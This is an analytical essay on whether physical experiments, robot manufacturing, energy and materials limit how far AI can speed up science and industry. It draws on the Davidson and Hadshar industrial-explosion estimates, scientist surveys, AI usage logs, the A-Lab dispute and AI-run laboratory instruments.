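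Without the extra workers, the gain is sixfold. In the 100-week project used to illustrate Amdahl's law, that would cut building from 25 weeks to about 4. If thinking were also 100 times faster, the project would take about 40 weeks, including 35 weeks of testing.

An AI's instructions may also be a poor substitute for practice. A camera might measure the heat of a furnace more accurately than an eighteenth-century steelmaker could, but a new worker would still need practice to learn to handle the crucible.

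### Robots that build robots

Because human workers can only become so productive, Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to replace them gradually. Once robots can do all the work of making robots, including building the factories and machine tools, their number can keep doubling without human labour. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. *The Industrial Explosion* uses two methods to estimate how fast the stock could double with present technology and abundant AI to control the machines.

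The first method compares output with physical capital. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output had been new capital, they could have doubled their stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that other adjustments roughly cancel out.

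The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. Such a robot costs about $100,000. If it matched a very good human worker and ran day and night, it would do work worth about $240,000 a year and repay its cost in five months. But new factories normally take one or two years to build, and building them faster costs more, so the note lengthens the estimate to one to two years. It then halves this, because AI would replace the human designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

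Both methods give about a year or less, but the note's appendix ends with "a few years", so the estimate seems unsettled. The prices and output are real data, but robots that can do every manual job are an assumption. The first method also assumes that makers of food, fuel and medicines could produce machine tools instead, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply them.

For comparison, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer, gives peak growth rates of 13.2% a year for South Korea's physical capital and 14.2% a year for China's electricity production between 2004 and 2007. At those rates, either quantity would take more than five years to double.

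The engineer thinks AI could beat these records, because skilled labour makes up much of the cost of complicated machines. A medical scanner can cost over $1 million partly because manufacturers spread the cost of specialised equipment and expertise over few units. If AI supplied the expertise almost free, scanners might become much cheaper without any more steel. This is plausible, but the post's breakdown of costs came from an AI model, and the engineer did not trust its precise figures.

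Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to multiply faster as they become cheaper to make. Using learning curves from other industries, they estimate that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If three doublings are needed and the first takes a year, the number of robots will rise 512-fold in a little over five years. If the first takes three years, the same rise will take nearly 16. These curves attribute the whole fall in cost to production, but in American war industries only about half of the fall was associated with a product's own cumulative output. Robots might therefore need about twice as many doublings for each doubling of the growth rate, unless AI could make the other cost-saving improvements by itself.

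The note suggests that very small machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence by themselves, although they do show that physical things can multiply quickly. Fruit flies live on ready-made food and do not have to smelt metal or make computer chips. But a LessWrong reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design.

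### Materials, energy, dexterity and construction time

Robots need metals and other materials, whose prices would rise sharply if demand doubled every year. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. One reader disagrees because a shortage of good land kept people poor for most of history. The modern record is more encouraging, but it comes from economies that doubled over decades, which gave people time to adapt.

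Slow construction does not by itself stop fast growth. If a mine takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, builders can start work today on enough mines for eight times the present demand. They would need known deposits, permission to dig and a great deal of labour, which robots might supply. New mines often take more than ten years from discovery to production, partly because of exploration and permits. Even the first mines built this way would take three years, so early growth would depend on existing ones.

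Energy sets a clearer limit with present technology. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so even if all its output went into making more panels, it could power the manufacture of only one a year. If the robots, mines and factories used four-fifths of the electricity, each new panel would take five years.

Better technology could loosen this limit. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in a few days on sunlight, so physics does not require a payback time of a year. Epoch AI cites a design by Damon Binder for a minimal solar power system that, with abundant robot labour, could double within weeks. Such a design can be checked against the laws of physics, but nobody has built this one at scale.

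Davidson and Hadshar mostly assume away the problem of dexterity, since their estimates begin once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. They argue that such control must be possible because people have it. But a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and repairs itself, so skilled control may not be enough without better hardware. They expect physical work to be automated later than cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to gather.

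How long a factory takes to build depends heavily on organisation. Tesla began building a car factory in Shanghai in January 2019 and delivered the first cars from it before the end of the year. Davidson and Hadshar think people can build ambitious factories in under a year when they try hard. But robots also need chips, and chip factories usually take several years to build and equip.

Better robots would also need testing. If a new joint has to survive five years of continuous work, engineers cannot spend five years running it at normal speed if the number of robots is to double every year. They could use heavier loads to wear it out sooner, but they would first have to know that heavier loads cause the same kind of wear.

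## Evidence from laboratories that use AI

AI has made it much easier for many laboratories to develop ideas than it was two years ago, but they still have mostly the same furnaces, microscopes and mice. If tests and labour limit research, these laboratories should be accumulating untested ideas. The evidence comes from surveys, logs of what scientists ask AI to do, and a few experiments in which AI chose the settings or ran the instruments.

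### A growing backlog of ideas

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech in *AI in Science: Early Insights*. They also analysed about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models and catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on research.

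Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* had already called checking AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

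This is what one would expect if thinking had become easier and testing had not, but physical tests were the main constraint for only a minority of the scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter of them named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

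Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its work. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Mathematicians and programmers can check by reading a proof or some code, but biologists often have to do an experiment. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the highest share of their saved time on checking.

A laboratory's backlog can grow without reducing its discoveries. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year, and AI raises the number its staff have each year from 25 to 100. The backlog then grows by 80 a year instead of 5, but the laboratory tests as many ideas as before and may discover more because it has more to choose from. If the staff's ranking of ideas has a correlation of 0.4 with the ideas' real value, then by the formula for choosing drug candidates, their favourite out of ten ideas would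 be 0.62 standard deviations above average, and their favourite out of a hundred would be 1.00 above.

The survey did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth testing. He hopes AI will also help rank them, for example by scoring their feasibility, novelty and expected value. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which may be easier to test but may also teach them less.

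The survey has other weaknesses. Hall notes that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Bottlenecks also move for reasons unrelated to AI. A project that began two years ago will often have reached its experiments by now, and a laboratory that loses a grant will build up a backlog.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

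### What scientists ask AI to do

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on usage logs, which do not depend on anyone's memory, from about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), compares the sessions with how scientists divide their research time. Claude Code, in the last column, is Anthropic's programming tool.

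| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Gathering data takes scientists more time than either of the other activities but accounts for the fewest Claude sessions. This gap between time and use is widest where scientists collect data physically, as with clinical or biochemical samples. Chemists and medical researchers also accounted for a smaller share of Claude use than of scientists, while computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians accounted for a larger one.

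These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the sessions. When Anthropic tested it on artificial transcripts, it picked the right task only 69% of the time, though it identified fields more reliably. The figures for research time are also estimates that rely on a language model.

Scientists keep some non-physical work for themselves too. Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated generating ideas and gathering data as the most important parts of research but used Claude relatively little for either. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a general pattern in which scientists use AI most where it already works well and less on the problems they consider hardest.

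OpenAI found a similar concentration among ChatGPT users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish tasks sooner.

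Anthropic's economists estimated that scientists who made full use of today's AI could hand over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). If a study's hours came one after another, removing 38% of them would make it 1.6 times as fast, and removing 52% would make it 2.1 times as fast.

In the economists' model, present AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. Output rises 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every step that is not physical. The economists present these figures as scenarios based on assumptions, and the larger one applies only to fields with very little physical work. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold gain is possible only if the physical steps take about 6% of the time. If they take 30%, AI could achieve at most a 3.3-fold gain.

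Surveys and logs don't measure how many discoveries scientists make. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they began using AI. In 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up materials research.

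### Robots that run the furnaces

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders automatically. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Software chooses the first recipes using models trained on published papers. It then works out from the X-ray pattern which materials have formed, and tries another recipe if there is too little of the target material.

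In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, or about 21 a day. Recipes based on published papers produced 35 of the 41, and the laboratory made the other six by changing recipes that had failed.

Chemists soon disputed the results. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Many of the targets were predicted by computer to contain two metals in a regular pattern, but in real crystals the two metals often mix at random. The critics argued that about two-thirds of the products were probably known materials with this random mixing. They also found that the software had matched some X-ray patterns badly, and that a trained chemist would have noticed the errors. Ceder accepted that a person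 could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

The dispute concerns what the laboratory learned from its experiments and doesn't affect the evidence on throughput, since the robots did run 21 recipes a day. If the software misidentifies a product, the next recipe is based on a wrong result, and a faster laboratory makes more of these mistakes.

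Robots also can't make the powders react faster. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and the team attributed 11 of those failures to slow reactions. A chemist might get around a slow reaction by choosing different ingredients, but repeating the same recipe would not help.

### Three materials at the first attempt

Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, tried to reduce the number of tests. They extended Google's Co-Scientist, which had previously only proposed hypotheses, to work with real laboratories. In one project, AI chose the conditions for growing single-layer sheets of three semiconductors: molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide. All three grew at the first attempt.

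Such sheets form when a furnace turns the ingredients into vapour, which reacts on a surface. The grower must choose the temperatures, gas flows, quantities and times. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (Sun 孙, 2026) profiles Haozhe Wang, whose laboratory at Duke University took part. Wang's students used to compare the conditions in different papers, adapt them to their own furnace and expect months of trial and error, because published recipes often work only with the original laboratory's equipment and habits. Given the papers and a description of the Duke equipment, the AI produced a recipe in minutes.

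This differs from automating the furnace. Suppose a new material normally takes 40 runs at two a week, or 20 weeks. Five furnaces sharing the runs would take four weeks. If the first recipe works, the old furnace alone can do the work in less than a week, even though each run takes as long as before.

The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the answer is often in old data. Many laboratories had grown these three materials before, so the AI had to adapt known recipes to a particular furnace. The result is much weaker evidence about materials that nobody has made.

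The study also didn't include a comparison with an experienced grower who had the same papers and an afternoon to think. The expected months of trial and error are the students' estimate, and the three materials are closely related. Growing a sheet once is also easier than growing it reliably, and Sun points out that the hard part is often getting the same result a hundred times.

In another project in the same paper, Co-Scientist went beyond known recipes and designed a safe way to grow MXenes in a partly automated reactor. MXenes are very thin materials that contain metal and carbon or nitrogen. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled a known MXene. As at the A-Lab, making the material was not enough to identify it, and the researchers need further experiments to confirm its atomic structure.

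Co-Scientist used only a few images to predict the patterns that engineered bacteria form as they spread, at different doses of a chemical that switches on their added genes. Its predictions matched the laboratory's unpublished measurements, which it could not have read. If such predictions prove reliable, biologists could measure a few doses and calculate the rest, much as Durand and Lesley used about a dozen tests to draw a propeller's whole performance curve.

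AI does not always propose things that are worth testing. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the start-up Discovered Materials, tests whether AI models can find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked computer chips. Seven models each found between 1.3 and 4 materials per run that passed the computer checks, but only one material from any of them had a plausible recipe. More furnaces would not solve that problem, because most of the proposals fail before anyone could begin an experiment. The company is still trying to make the materials, and newer versions of several of the models have since come out.

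### Connecting AI to instruments

Much of the work in an automated laboratory goes into getting the machines to work together. Each instrument usually has its own software, and a specialist may need weeks or months to connect several of them. Anthropic told R&D World that it kept running into this problem when it used AI in laboratories and factories. Anthropic and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia research campus began developing the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI systems to operate physical equipment. The standard also works with other companies' models, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

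The standard gives every device the same simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. Each device also comes with a description of what it can measure, what the AI may adjust and which safety limits apply. The AI can then operate instruments one step at a time or write a program that runs them without further reasoning from the AI. Anthropic describes Claude learning to align a laser by moving it slightly, looking at the beam through a camera and trying again. Claude then wrote a program that did the whole alignment with a single command.

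Anthropic says connecting equipment takes only hours or minutes with the standard. At Carnegie Mellon University, an AI used the standard to coordinate a robotic arm, a machine that dispenses liquids and a plate reader, which measures many small samples at once. The laboratory could then measure the effects of different doses about three times as fast. If thinking became 100 times as fast, the 100-week project used to illustrate Amdahl's law would take about 60 weeks. If every test also became three times as fast, it would take about 37 weeks.

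QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, used the standard to keep its lasers at the precise frequency they need. An AI developed a controller that restores the frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. If a laser drifted off frequency ten times a day, somebody would have to step in about once a fortnight instead of every time.

Anthropic chose to publicise these early projects, so they are poor evidence of what a typical laboratory would gain. But they do show how much laboratory time people spend connecting, watching and resetting machines. Capable, the start-up that reorganised its animal testing, saved time in a similar way.

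People still have to deal with many of the failures. At Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude was running a routine protein test when foam in the samples caused errors. Claude treated the errors as software faults until the researchers explained that the problem was physical and needed a physical remedy. Anthropic accepts that Claude's understanding of the physical world still requires expert supervision. The standard also can't operate equipment that has no programming interface.

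Some of the missing knowledge is tacit, like the Sheffield steelmakers' judgement of heat. To try to capture this knowledge under Anthropic's standard, an AI interviews the people who use a machine and records what they know, such as the weight of a robotic arm. This should work well for facts that people can put into words, but a technician who notices foam at a glance may never think to mention it.

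Robots can also do only a narrow range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that laboratories can automate some chemistry experiments but few others, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can cost more than most researchers can afford.

The examples differ in what they saved.

| Example | What changed | Main saving |
|---|---|---|
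| A-Lab | Robots ran the furnaces day and night | More tests per day |
| Carnegie Mellon | AI coordinated the instruments | More tests per day, less labour |
| QuEra | AI kept the lasers at the right frequency | Less labour |
| Semiconductor sheets at Duke | AI chose the growing conditions | Fewer tests |
| Engineered bacteria | AI predicted the results at other doses | Possibly fewer tests |

The evidence that laboratories using AI need fewer tests is newer and more limited than the evidence that they have higher throughput. But it matters more for the boldest forecasts, because skipping a test also avoids the wait for its result.

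### Why mathematics moved first

AI has advanced research fastest in mathematics, where it has solved well-known open problems, while biologists and chemists have seen nothing comparable. Codreanu attributes the difference to how easily results can be checked. A computer can check each step of a proof against formal rules, but somebody has to make a new protein and test it in a living system to check what it does.

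If this is right, mathematics is an early example of what abundant AI reasoning can achieve without waiting for physical tests. Biology would lag because its tests are slow, even if AI reasoned equally well in both fields.

But easy checking also helps developers make AI better at mathematics. In reinforcement learning, they give a model millions of problems, check its answers automatically and strengthen the reasoning that led to the right ones. This is much harder when each answer takes a month to check in the laboratory. AI may therefore lag in biology partly because it is less capable at biology than at mathematics.

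The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If slow experiments hold biology back, even an excellent AI biologist would spend much of its time waiting for them. If the problem is training, an AI that learned to reason well in mathematics and programming might apply that skill to biology and need fewer experiments. Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan a similar question about general skills.

Anthropic's logs cannot show whether scientists make little use of AI for physical tasks because the tasks are slow to test or because AI is hard to train for them. Its economists had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task, and examined suitability for reinforcement learning as one reason for the differences. Scientists used Claude for the highest-rated fifth of tasks two to four times as much as their working time on those tasks would suggest, and hardly at all for the lowest-rated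 fifth. Most physical tasks were in the lowest fifth, and these tend to have both problems, so low use fits either explanation.

Better evidence would come from fields where only one of the explanations applies. Philosophy needs no laboratory, but no computer can check whether its arguments are right. AI has not produced a series of results in philosophy like the one in mathematics, which suggests that not needing physical tests is not enough by itself to make such results possible. This is weak evidence, because philosophers rarely agree on what counts as a solution.

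In drug design, by contrast, AI has become good at designing molecules, but the drugs still spend years in trials, so slow testing clearly matters even where AI is skilled. Slow testing and the limits of AI's skill probably both hold back progress, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### More code than software

Software is another useful comparison, because programmers can test their work on a computer in seconds or minutes. If physical tests were the only obstacle to faster progress, AI should have increased the output of finished software about as much as it increased the amount of code written.

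In 2026 the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%.

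This calculation is rough, because 180% is the largest effect the economists found, more code does not always mean more progress, and each release may now contain more improvements than before. But a gap this large suggests that steps other than writing code limit software development. Programmers have to decide what to build, review one another's changes, fit them into existing programs and persuade people to use the result. AI could eventually take over some of the thinking this involves, but other parts depend on agreement between people or on customers' attention.

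Laboratories have similar steps, such as winning grants and passing peer review. This may be why most of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey did not name experiments or data collection as their main constraint.
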